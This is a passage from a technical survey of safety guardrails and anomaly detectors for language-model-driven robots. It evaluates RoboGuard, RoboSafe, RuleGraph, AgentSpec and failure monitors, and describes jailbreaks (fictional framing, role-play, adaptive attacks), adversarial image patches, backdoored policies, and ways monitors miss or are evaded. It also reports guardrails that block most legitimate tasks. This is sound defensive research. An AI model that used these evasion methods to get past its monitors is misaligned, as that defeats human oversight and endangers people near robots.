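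Software can test a plan with an automaton, a small set of states and the moves between them. The rule that "start" must not come before "clear" needs three states: waiting, released and broken. The automaton begins in "waiting" and reads the plan one action at a time. From there, "clear" moves it to "released" and "start" moves it to "broken". It never leaves either of those states. The plan passes unless the automaton finishes in "broken".

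This formula is still wrong for an order of 200 brackets. Once the cell has been clear a single time, the automaton stays in "released", so the press could close on the arm during the second cycle. The engineer needs a further rule that applies afresh after every loading:

G (load → X ((not start) W clear))

From the step after any load, the press may not start until the cell is clear again. The mistake is easy to make, and a plan with only one cycle would not reveal it.

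A plan with its steps in the correct order can also be unsafe when it runs, because an operator may reach into the cell in the second between "clear" and "start". The guardrail therefore needs another rule, G (start → cell_empty), where cell_empty is a live sensor reading that the software checks just before the press moves.

### RoboGuard

Engineers can write such formulas by hand for one press, but a robot that moves around an office faces a different scene every few minutes. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to write the formulas. RoboGuard starts with a description of the robot's possible actions and a few general rules. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

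While the robot works, it builds a map that records which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each region. A separate model, which the paper calls the root of trust, receives the map and the general rules, reasons through each rule in turn, and then writes formulas for the present scene. If the map places a person beside a region called sidewalk_2, the model might write G (not goto(sidewalk_2)), which forbids the robot from going there. To stop the robot from blocking an exit, the model's instructions suggest a formula of the form G (goto(a) → F (not goto(a))). The robot may drive to the exit but must later go somewhere else, so a plan that ends at the exit fails.

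The root-of-trust model never receives the user's request, so it isn't exposed to an attacker's prompt that makes the planner respond as if it were acting in a film.

RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton and runs the plan through it. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as synthesis, which should return a safe plan that keeps as much of the proposed one as possible. For example, it could reorder load, start, clear as load, clear, start. But the algorithm in their paper returns the whole plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the safety formula, which constrains the robot without giving it anything to do. This fits with Taheri and colleagues' finding that RoboGuard seldom completed the legitimate part of a mixed request.

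Ravichandran and colleagues also give a proof that the output always satisfies the formulas, whatever plan the planner proposes. This guarantee is useful against a manipulated planner, but it doesn't prevent harms that the formulas fail to rule out.

They tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They built the simulated scenes from maps a real robot had made of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park, adding and removing objects at random. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each version in three environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The table shows how often an attack succeeded.

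| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed fictional frame | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that adapts to RoboGuard's decisions | — | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | — | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the formulas | — | 3.8% |
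| The same, with access to both | — | 5.2% |

The paper's claim that the attack success rate fell from 92.3% to under 2.5% applies to attacks prepared in advance. An attacker who knows the map and the formulas succeeds about twice as often, at 5.2%, though that is still only about 11 successes in 210 trials.

The researchers then put the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. In one run, the planner was told to find a person and drive into them. The map had no people on it at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot found someone, the trusted model wrote a new formula that forbade the robot to approach them.

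RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, in simulation or on the real robot. However, these were requests such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, which carry little risk of breaking the rules. A task that brings the robot close to people, such as handing someone a tool, would be a much better test of false positives.

Most of the protection depends on how carefully the trusted model reasons. In the office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the normal system. That rose to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also more random.

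Each check takes one model call and about 4,300 tokens. The adaptive attacks needed 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens, which Ravichandran and colleagues present as an extra burden on the attacker. That burden is light because the attacker uses those tokens only when attacking, while the robot's owner must check every plan.

### Testing every action

RoboGuard evaluates a sequence of actions. *RoboSafe* describes a guardrail that runs before each action and checks both the current scene and the robot's recent actions. Its standard example is turning on a microwave, which is safe with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork.

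Before the robot acts, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. The guardrail then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier situations. The model uses these cases to write predicates as short pieces of code, such as a test of whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. Ordinary software runs the code and blocks the action if any predicate detects a danger, leaving a record that an engineer can read.

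For hazards that depend on earlier steps, the model reads the instruction at the start of the task and writes predicates of three kinds. All of them have close equivalents in temporal logic:

- A prerequisite requires one action before another. The robot must take the fork out before it switches on the microwave, or (not microwave_on) W remove_fork.
- An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps. If the limit is two, the rule for a stove is G (stove_on → (X stove_off or X X stove_off)).
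- An adjacency rule requires the follow-up at the very next step, or G (a → X b).

In a household simulator, three kinds of planner based on GPT-4o carried out 84.1% of hazardous tasks on average without a guardrail and 4.8% with the RoboSafe guardrail. RoboSafe also reduced their success on safe tasks from 96.2% to 89.0%. When the researchers added a role-playing jailbreak, 5.2% of hazardous tasks succeeded with RoboSafe. They attribute this low rate to predicates that depend on the scene and the robot's past actions, which the attacker's wording does not change.

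Verifying an action before executing it reportedly added only 0.02 seconds, raising the total from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. A large model can hardly inspect an image and write code that quickly, so the figure probably covers running the predicates but not producing them. Anyone using the method on a moving machine should measure the time the whole process takes.

### Replanning after a rejection

A guardrail that only blocks actions leaves the task unfinished, whether that is making brackets or letting in a plumber. Like a judge model, a rule checker can also send its reason back to the planner. AgentSpec can report which rule the proposed action broke. RoboSafe gives more specific feedback because each of its temporal predicates identifies the missing action. If the robot has left the stove on too long, the guardrail inserts "turn off the stove" and then returns to the original plan.

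An automaton that checks a plan against a rule also shows, with almost no extra computation, which step breaks the rule. In the plan "load, start, clear", the automaton enters the "broken" state at step 2, so the planner can keep step 1 and replan only from step 2 onward. This saves a lot of work in a plan with 800 steps.

Taheri and colleagues built their system, RuleGraph, around this kind of repair. It removes the harmful parts of an instruction and derives a safe goal from the rest. It also turns six general principles into rules for the scene, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife", and selects those relevant to the request. The planner then writes a separate plan for each selected rule, all with the same goal. A judge model checks each plan against its rule and returns any objection along with the part of the plan that was still safe. The planner has up to seven rounds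 to pass this check.

RuleGraph next merges the plans in pairs. Each merged plan must satisfy the rules of both its parents, and the merging continues until one plan satisfies every rule. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to put a remote, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television, and balance an open bottle on top of the television. RuleGraph drops the bottle from the goal. Three rules about protecting objects remain, so RuleGraph starts with three plans. It merges two of them, then merges the result with the third.

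If a plan still breaks a rule after its last round, RuleGraph revises the goal and starts again. It refuses the request if the new goal is unsafe, impossible or the same as the old one.

Unlike RoboGuard's formulas, RuleGraph's rules are in ordinary language, and a model decides whether a plan follows them. The only mechanical check is whether the actions are possible, for example whether the robot's hands are empty before it picks something up. RuleGraph is therefore more like a group of judges, each with a narrow task, than a formal proof.

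On the 70 harmful requests from RoboGuard's benchmark, no attack succeeded against RuleGraph, which handled 98.6% of the requests correctly. An adaptive attacker who could see its internal decisions also failed every time. In a separate test, RuleGraph completed all 40 safe instructions. On the 97 long instructions, a version that handled all the rules in one plan let 2.1% of attacks through and completed 67.0% of tasks correctly. The full system let none through and completed 83.5% correctly, so splitting up the rules mainly helped the robot complete tasks correctly.

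These are excellent results, but the samples are small. Zero successes in 70 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of around 4%. The method also seems to need a lot of compute. With eight relevant rules, it needs eight plans, then four, two and one, and each plan takes at least one call to the planner and one to the judge. That makes 30 calls before any repairs, unless some of the plans are identical.

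Replanning can also produce another unsafe plan. If an adversarial prompt is still in the planner's context, the new plan may cause the same harm in a different way, such as by releasing door 3 after the guardrail has blocked the release of door 2. A rule that names only door 2 would allow this. RuleGraph reduces the risk by giving the planner a new goal and checking that this goal does not reintroduce the harm just removed.

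The planner may also satisfy a rule in name only. If it is told that the press started before "clear", it can add a step called "clear". That step makes the plan safe only if it triggers a real sensor check and the machine waits for the result.

If a rule blocks an action partway through a task, the planner may need to undo earlier actions. For example, if the home assistant has disarmed the alarm before a rule stops it from unlocking the door, a new plan that only sends the resident a message breaks no rule but leaves the alarm off. The planner therefore needs the current state as well as the reason for the rejection, and the rules should require it to turn the alarm back on.

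Feedback can help the attacker. In RoboGuard's adaptive tests, access to the formulas raised the attack success rate modestly, from 2.5% to 3.8%. A guardrail can give its reasons to the planner while telling the visitor at the intercom only that the door will stay shut. It should also limit the number of attempts. If each independent attempt had a 5.2% chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. After two or three rejections, the system should go into its safe state and call a person.

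### Where rules break

A list of allowed actions blocks unfamiliar ones, but most rules for a general-purpose robot have to name particular dangers. RoboGuard failed in some cases that depended on subtle meaning, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The rule "no knives near people" does not cover the hammer, but banning every heavy or sharp object would stop the robot from doing much in a workshop.

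Using a model to write rules does not remove this problem. Wang, Poskitt and Sun asked OpenAI's 2024 model o1 to write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. Another, meant to prevent dangerous pouring, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For cars, the model limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. The researchers recommend more precise requirements, which would leave much of the work to people.

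Even a correct rule fails if the description of the scene is wrong. RoboSafe's predicate for the microwave works if the camera has recorded the fork, but a closed microwave door may hide it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. Isolating the trusted model from the user's words doesn't prevent these failures, because the map comes from the robot's sensors. An attacker who can move objects, cover a warning sign or put up a false one may be able to change the formulas without speaking to the robot.

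Temporal logic also leaves out a lot of physics. In the press example, "start" is a single step, with no force, speed or stopping distance. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the notation may not suit cases where the machine's dynamics are critical to safety, and a closing press is one of those cases.

The most worrying failures come from wrong formulas, because the automaton enforces them just as it enforces correct ones. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests to such an error. RoboGuard accepted the request to leave an oven on with its door open because the trusted model had written G (not switchoff(oven)). This formula forbids turning the oven off, so RoboGuard would have rejected a plan to make the kitchen safe.

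In another case, the request was to move a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet, which silently disables it. RoboGuard's trusted model generated rules that forbade switching the detector off but not moving it. The rules also required the detector to end up on the closet shelf, which was what the attacker wanted. This is worse than having no guardrail, because it forces the robot to complete the attack. It's unclear where the requirement came from, since the trusted model isn't supposed to receive the request. Perhaps the scene description hinted at the shelf, or the version that Taheri and colleagues ran differed from the original.

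Taheri and colleagues describe SELP, a planning system that translates a user's command into temporal logic several times and keeps the version on which most attempts agree. The same approach could filter out occasional errors in safety formulas, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. Testing each new formula on a few plans whose correct result is already known would help more. For the oven formula, a plan that turns the oven off should pass and one that leaves it on should fail, so even these two plans would have exposed the error.

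Such tests are hard to prepare for a home robot because they must cover scenes that nobody has anticipated. The robot cell has only one press, one arm and a short list of actions, so its engineers can write the formulas themselves. They can test them on the sequence "load, start, clear" and on a second cycle without a "clear", and leave the final decision to close the press to a certified safety controller.

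## Flagging behaviour that departs from normal operation

An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from records of the machine working normally, so it doesn't need the descriptions or examples of harm that rules and judge models rely on. This is attractive because developers have few examples of the worst outcomes. Kim and colleagues point out that real-world robot data rarely contain catastrophic failures.

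But a detector of unusual behaviour can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. When the robot cell first makes a new kind of bracket, the arm moves through positions that appear nowhere in the records, so a detector may well flag this although nobody is in danger. At the entrance, an intruder gets in by giving the name of the ten o'clock visitor. The system finds the name on the list, notifies the desk and releases door 2, as it has done hundreds of times before, so nothing about its behaviour is unusual.

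### From recorded runs to a score

The engineer first records normal runs, which should cover the tasks, lighting and operators expected in use. Someone also has to check the records, because if an intruder talked their way in during recording, a detector trained on them will treat that visit as normal.

Next, the detector gives each moment of a run an anomaly score, a number that rises as the behaviour becomes less like the records. Detectors compute this score in several ways.

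One is to measure distance in the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that a vision-language-action model computes from the camera image and instruction before it produces a movement. Similar situations tend to give similar numbers. The detector can measure the distance to the few most similar recorded moments, or to the average of them all. The Mahalanobis distance does the latter and allows for how much each number normally varies. For features that vary independently, its square is

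D² = ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

where x is the present value of a feature, μ its normal average and σ its normal spread (standard deviation). Suppose there are only two features, the arm's speed and the gripper's height. The speed averages 0.5 metres per second with a spread of 0.05, and the height averages 30 centimetres with a spread of 10. At 0.7 metres per second and 40 centimetres, the speed is four spreads from its average and the height only one, so D² is 16 + 1 = 17. Almost all of the score comes from the speed.

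Another method measures how much a robot policy (a model that chooses the robot's movements) varies in the actions it proposes. Many policies involve some randomness, so the detector can sample several actions for the same moment and add up how much they vary in each direction. If ten samples all put the gripper within a centimetre of the same point, the score is low. If five go to the left of a vase and five to the right, the score is high, even though either route would be fine. The 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a related method called STAC. A policy typically predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out the beginning and then predicts again, so successive predictions overlap. STAC detects erratic behaviour by measuring how far the overlapping parts disagree. The thesis adds a vision-language model to check whether the task is making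 progress.

The detector can also use prediction error. A model trained on normal runs predicts the next state, such as where the arm will be in a tenth of a second, and the score is the difference between the prediction and what the sensors record. This works well when a bracket slips or the arm hits something. It does little to catch a door opening for the wrong person, because the model predicts that the door will open on command regardless of who is outside.

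### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false flags without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The engineer takes scores from *n* normal runs that played no part in training the detector, and chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate *a*. The threshold is the score with this rank, counting from the smallest:

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With 99 runs and a rate of 0.05, the formula gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The detector flags any new run that scores higher.

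This works because a new normal run that resembles the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability. This 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate has about a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%.

Lower rates need more data. A 5% rate requires at least 19 runs and a 0.1% rate at least 999. The robot cell completes that many press cycles in five orders of 200 brackets, but the smart lock would take far longer.

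The guarantee holds only while new normal runs resemble the old ones. If someone fits brighter lamps above the robot cell, every camera image changes and the detector may flag most of the day's runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many attacks the detector catches, because the calculation uses only normal runs. A detector that scored every run at random would still meet the guarantee by flagging 5% of normal runs, but it would catch only 5% of attacks.

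A run usually includes many checks, and each one adds a chance of a false flag. If a detector makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a normal run has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing them all. The detector therefore flags about 64% of normal runs. Real checks are correlated, since one camera frame looks much like the next, so the true share is probably between 5% and 64%.

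The engineer can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole runs, applying the formula to the highest score from each of the 99 runs. Suppose this gives a threshold of 2.0 for the robot cell. Here are some invented scores for two press cycles.

| Step | Normal cycle | Cycle in which the bracket slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Withdraw | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Close press | 1.6 | Not reached |
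| Unload | 1.0 | Not reached |
| Highest score | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The detector flags the second cycle as the arm withdraws, and the press stays open. Even with this calibration, a 5% false-alarm rate per cycle would stop an order of 200 brackets about ten times. A 0.1% rate would cause about one needless stop every five orders.

A single threshold for the whole run can be too crude, because some moments are normally less predictable than others. The detector can instead set the threshold at each moment to the average score of normal runs at that moment, plus a margin. The engineer chooses the margins so that 95% of normal runs stay below the threshold from start to finish.

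### Detectors for learned robot policies

Most of this research aims to detect ordinary failures, such as a dropped object, rather than attacks. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs alone and uses a time-varying conformal threshold. They compared several scores, two of which did best:

- For logpZO, a network learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre, and the squared distance is its score.
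- For random network distillation (RND), one network with fixed random weights turns each observation and planned action into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list on successful runs. Its errors grow when the data are unfamiliar.

The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. Guessing would give 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score for each setting, so a developer choosing one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

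Computing the logpZO score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step. STAC took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 predictions each time, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the tests on the real robot.

Tests on the real robot also showed how fragile the thresholds are. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. When the thresholds had been set under familiar conditions, most of the scores led to many more false flags, in some cases for nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes deserved a flag, because the robot was often slow or jerky. Recording successful runs under the new conditions helped, but that requires knowing about the changes beforehand.

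*SAFE* (2025) argues that treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is too strict for a robot that is supposed to take on new tasks. Its detector therefore learns from both successful and failed runs, so it is only partly an anomaly detector. A small network computes a failure score from the policy's internal features. This approach is based on the observation that features from failing runs tend to cluster together, whatever the task.

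The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks that the detector had not seen in training, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. The best alternative, which has no trained network and compares the distances to the nearest features from successful and failed runs, averaged 74%. The gain from training a network is modest, but the check takes less than a millisecond. The conformal guarantee is weaker here than it looks, because the researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks and tested on new ones.

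Two detectors from 2026 also use the policy's internal computations. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, found that simple probes matched or beat separate vision-language models at detecting failures. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks where a policy directs its attention, including to the objects involved in the task. Rewording instructions without changing their meaning was enough to cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available policy, from 100% to 48%. Across four policies, the monitor caught 87% to 100% of the resulting failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. These results are good, but some rest on very few failures (11 for one policy), and *OGAM* notes that the observed false-stop rates do not establish a bound. The median stop also came 5 to 12 seconds into the run, which would be far too late for a closing press.

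### Results under attack

There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks, and most of it concerns doctored images or tampered models rather than adversarial prompts in words. For software agents, the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found no approach that directly tackles anomaly detection while an agent carries out its actions.

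Attacks that look strange are easier to detect than attacks that look natural. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested detectors on image patches that make a robot fail when they appear in its camera view. A detector based on distance to familiar features separated patched images from clean ones with an average AUC of 94% to 100%, depending on the patch and the policy. When the attack was instead a natural-looking second robot arm added to the image, the detector's AUC fell to 78% for one policy and 71% for the other. The extra arm still disrupted the robot's work, but its features were much closer to familiar ones.

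The paper's own method compares the camera image with the robot's joint sensors, whose readings a patch cannot change. It uses the joint positions and the robot's known shape to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then finds where the model's features resemble a robot. The score is the distance between the two locations, so it is high if the sensors place the arm on the left but the features place it on the right. The average AUC was at least 95% for every attack, including the extra arm. On a real robot, the method flagged all 20 attacked trials. It also had the model ignore the suspicious parts of the image, which raised the number of successful trials from 5 to 16.

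Wang, Xu and Li also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. These could evade it only when they were about as weak as a patch of random noise. But the method detects only attacks that disturb how the model perceives the robot itself, so it could miss an image that makes the model mistake one object for another.

A detector can also separate attacks from normal runs well and still raise few or no alarms. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) rebuilt two published monitors that measure disagreement between overlapping predictions, and set their thresholds on 500 clean simulated runs. An image patch cut the robot's success rate to 4%. One monitor flagged none of the attacked runs and the other flagged 2%, although their AUC was between 85% and 96%. The attacked runs mostly scored higher than the clean ones, but not high enough to cross thresholds designed to avoid false alarms.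 An operator should ask what share of attacks the detector catches at the threshold the machine will use.

The scores are low because the monitors measure only how much overlapping predictions differ, and the patch shifts them all by nearly the same amount. If three predictions put the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres and the patch adds 20 to each, the gripper ends up in the wrong place, but the differences between the predictions stay the same. Jiang proves that no score based only on these differences can detect a shift that is identical for every prediction, however large it is. A patch that stays in view produces a nearly uniform shift. When the attack instead disturbed each prediction separately, the monitors flagged 98% of runs on the same task. The experiments were all in simulation, but the proof also applies to real robots.

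*TMT* (2026) is the most direct test of whether anomaly detectors can recognise a coherent attack. The attacker tampers with the policy's training so that it works normally until a particular object appears. This requires more access than an adversarial prompt, but the resulting behaviour resembles that of a robot following an injected instruction, because the policy pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's without behaving erratically.

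The researchers adapted existing anomaly detectors to this attack in simulation. In one setup, they trained the detectors on normal runs of three tasks and tested them on seven others. In the other, they trained them on normal runs of all the tasks. The table also includes FIPER, which raises a flag only when the situation is unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also uncertain, and TMT, the paper's own detector.

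| Detector | New tasks: attacks caught / normal runs flagged | Familiar tasks: attacks caught / normal runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| logpZO | 0.3% / 41.4% | 99.6% / 11.6% |
| RND | 0.6% / 37.4% | 85.8% / 3.4% |
| FIPER | 5.1% / 1.1% | 69.6% / 3.8% |
| TMT | 83.4% / 8.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% |

On new tasks, logpZO flagged two-fifths of the legitimate runs and almost none of the attacked ones. Its AUC was 14%, meaning it usually scored a legitimate run as more abnormal than an attacked one. When trained on normal runs of every task, it flagged nearly all the attacked runs, but also more than one in nine legitimate runs.

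TMT did much better by measuring both the model's input and how the features change from one layer to the next. But it selects the layers to monitor after it has flagged an attack on a familiar task, so its results on new tasks depend on having detected that earlier attack.

A small test on a real robot gave more encouraging results. After training on two pick-and-place tasks, RND and TMT caught every attack on two other tasks without flagging any normal runs, and logpZO caught two-thirds of the attacks. These tasks may have resembled one another more than the simulated ones did. The real robot also ran a different policy, so its results are hard to compare with those from simulation.

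Detection is even harder when attackers adapt to the detector. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a robot's actions match its plan. The monitor detected some crude changes to the text, such as garbling all of it, almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the text was shuffled or when the attacker took the monitor into account.

### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar jobs

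An anomaly score depends only on how far the present run is from the recorded ones. If an attacker requests a familiar action and everything the detector measures matches a normal run, the distance is small and no threshold will separate the attack from normal use. A threshold low enough to flag the intruder at door 2 would also flag the real visitors. A legitimate new job gets a high score, however safe it is, because it is far from every recorded run.

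Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, show that a harmful purpose may barely change a robot's behaviour. They added either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as making a dog sick, to the instructions for five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. The policy π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% with a harmful one, depending on how bluntly the instruction stated the harm. A detector that looked only at the movements would have had almost no evidence to distinguish the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

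A second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every time the instruction included a reason, harmless or harmful, because its training had not prepared it for the extra sentence. A failure detector might have flagged all of these runs. It would then have appeared to provide excellent security in a test with only harmful requests, even though it would also have stopped every harmless request that came with a reason.

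Developers can also search the internal features for signs of harm instead of novelty. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) identifies patterns in a policy's features that correspond to harmful concepts and weakens them when the estimated risk is too high. Harm is the right thing to look for, but its signal may be faint. Karne and Balaji trained a probe on π0.5's features to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, and it flagged only 12% to 16% of the harmful ones. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the instructions that only implied it. The probe was nearly perfect on the language model π0.5 was built from, so training the model to control a robot seems to have made the signal harder to read.

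Adding context to the anomaly score, such as the time of day or what a home assistant has just read, can help detect some familiar actions that occur in unusual circumstances. The same applies to door-entry records and factory process data. However, each added detail also makes more legitimate situations look new, such as a resident coming home at three in the morning for the first time because of a late train. Context doesn't help when an attacker reproduces it, as when an intruder arrives at the expected time and gives the expected name.

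Before a new job starts, the operator can tell the system that the work will change. The robot cell can then run slowly, with someone watching, until it has recorded enough normal cycles to set a new threshold (at least 19 for a 5% false-alarm rate). The announcement must come from someone with authority over the cell, through a channel that the planner can't write to. Otherwise, an adversarial prompt could present an attack as a new job, and the detector would learn it as normal.

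## How often guardrails miss attacks and stop legitimate work

The developers of each guardrail tested it on tasks and attacks they chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests six guardrails on the same simulated robot, with the same requests and attacks. Most did much worse on it than in their developers' tests.

### Six guardrails on one robot

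The benchmark uses 300 safe and 300 unsafe household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The unsafe ones cover ten kinds of risk, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. A robot with 17 basic skills attempts the instructions in more than 80 virtual floor plans. One round of tests used GPT-4o as the robot's planner, and another used DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model from 2025.

Wang and colleagues altered the unsafe instructions with five published attacks. Three use templates that, for example, present the request as fiction or describe the harm in harmless-sounding words. The other two use software to search for wording that a planner will follow. For tasks with a known end state, a program checked whether the harm had occurred by comparing the objects in the simulator with that state. For the other tasks, GPT-4o judged the robot's actions.

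The table shows the results with GPT-4o as planner, averaged over the five attacks. The two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, read only text here. The last column shows the time the guardrail itself took on a safe task.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | False positive rate | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | — | — | 47.74% | — | — |
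| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 40.00% | 20.10% | 2.68% | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 21.67% | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| EMBGuard | Request | 33.07% | 19.72% | 18.06%* | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | 31.10% | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| MADRA | Request | 22.08% | 13.41% | 5.67%* | 9.72 s |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 3.34%* | 7.59 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 3.36% | 0.00 s |
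| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 91.00% | 22.81 s |

\* With DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner.

Every guardrail reduced harm, but none did best on every measure. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, took almost no time to run and barely interfered with ordinary work. The robot completed 63.76% of safe tasks with it and 64.77% without any guardrail. But AgentSpec let through four in five attacks.

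Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five scores, two for defence, two for usefulness and one for speed. Llama Guard's check on requests comes first and RoboSafe last, and the order is the same with both planners. This ranking is a poor guide to choosing a guardrail because it gives speed the same weight for every device, and a few seconds' delay matters much less at a front door than on a moving robot arm.

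### RoboSafe and the cost of stopping everything

RoboSafe, which has a model write code to test each action, allowed by far the least harm, but it hardly distinguished between unsafe episodes, where it intervened 92.76% of the time, and safe ones, where it intervened 91.00% of the time. A guardrail that stopped 93% of requests at random would have left harm in about 3.5% of attacks, slightly better than RoboSafe's 5.75%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboSafe intervened in 77.46% of unsafe episodes and 74.92% of safe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's strong defence to checking actions against the simulator's state just before they run, but most of the effect could come from stopping nearly everything.

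An intervention also doesn't always prevent harm. Against one attack, RoboSafe's bypass rate was 4.01% but its hazard success rate was 4.35%, so the robot must have caused harm in some episodes where the guardrail intervened. The guardrail may have intervened too late, or the planner may have produced another harmful plan.

*RoboSafe* reports that robots with the guardrail completed 89.0% of safe tasks, compared with 11.33% in the benchmark. Both evaluations used SafeAgentBench, the same simulator and GPT-4o as planner. Wang and colleagues found RoboSafe's checks too sensitive in harmless situations, but this doesn't explain why the guardrail raised so few false alarms in the *RoboSafe* evaluation.

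One possible explanation is the model that writes the tests. The developers tried several and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it performed best, so another model might have raised more false alarms. Another possible explanation is RoboSafe's memory. The guardrail saves new cases for later use if their code runs without errors, even if the verdict is wrong, so one false alarm could become an example that leads to more. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

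RoboSafe also had trouble in its developers' own tests with hazards that depend on the order of actions. On long tasks with such hazards, robots produced a safe plan 36.67% of the time with RoboSafe and 10.00% of the time without it.

### Why the developers' results did not hold up

RoboGuard, which has a trusted model write temporal-logic rules for each scene, cut the success rate of prepared attacks from 92.3% to 2.3% in its developers' tests. In the benchmark, it only halved harm, from 47.74% to 23.85%. Nobody has isolated the cause of this difference, so the following reasons are inferences.

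RoboGuard's general rules covered privacy, people and hazardous areas, but many of the benchmark's tasks damage property. Pouring water on a laptop may hurt nobody, so the original rules might not forbid it. Household hazards often depend on an object's condition, such as whether a mug is full, which RoboGuard's map may not record. A kitchen with many objects and appliances also gives the trusted model more chances to write a wrong formula.

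RoboGuard's bypass rate is also hard to reconcile with its hazard success rate. If it intervened in only 17.95% of unsafe episodes, it could have prevented harm in at most that many, leaving harm in at least 29.79%, but the measured figure was 23.85%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to replanning, but RoboGuard asks for a new plan only after rejecting one, which is itself an intervention. They may have counted an episode as a bypass if RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a revised one. If so, the bypass rate overstates how many attacks RoboGuard misses, and the hazard success rate is the better measure of its protection.

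AgentSpec's results are easier to explain because Wang, Poskitt and Sun had tested it on hazards they already knew when they wrote the rules. AgentSpec reduced harm by about a quarter in the benchmark and by a similar proportion in *RoboSafe*, where a role-playing jailbreak caused harm 86.9% of the time without a guardrail and 66.9% with AgentSpec. About as many hazardous tasks got past AgentSpec without the jailbreak, because its rules check actions and ignore the wording of the request.

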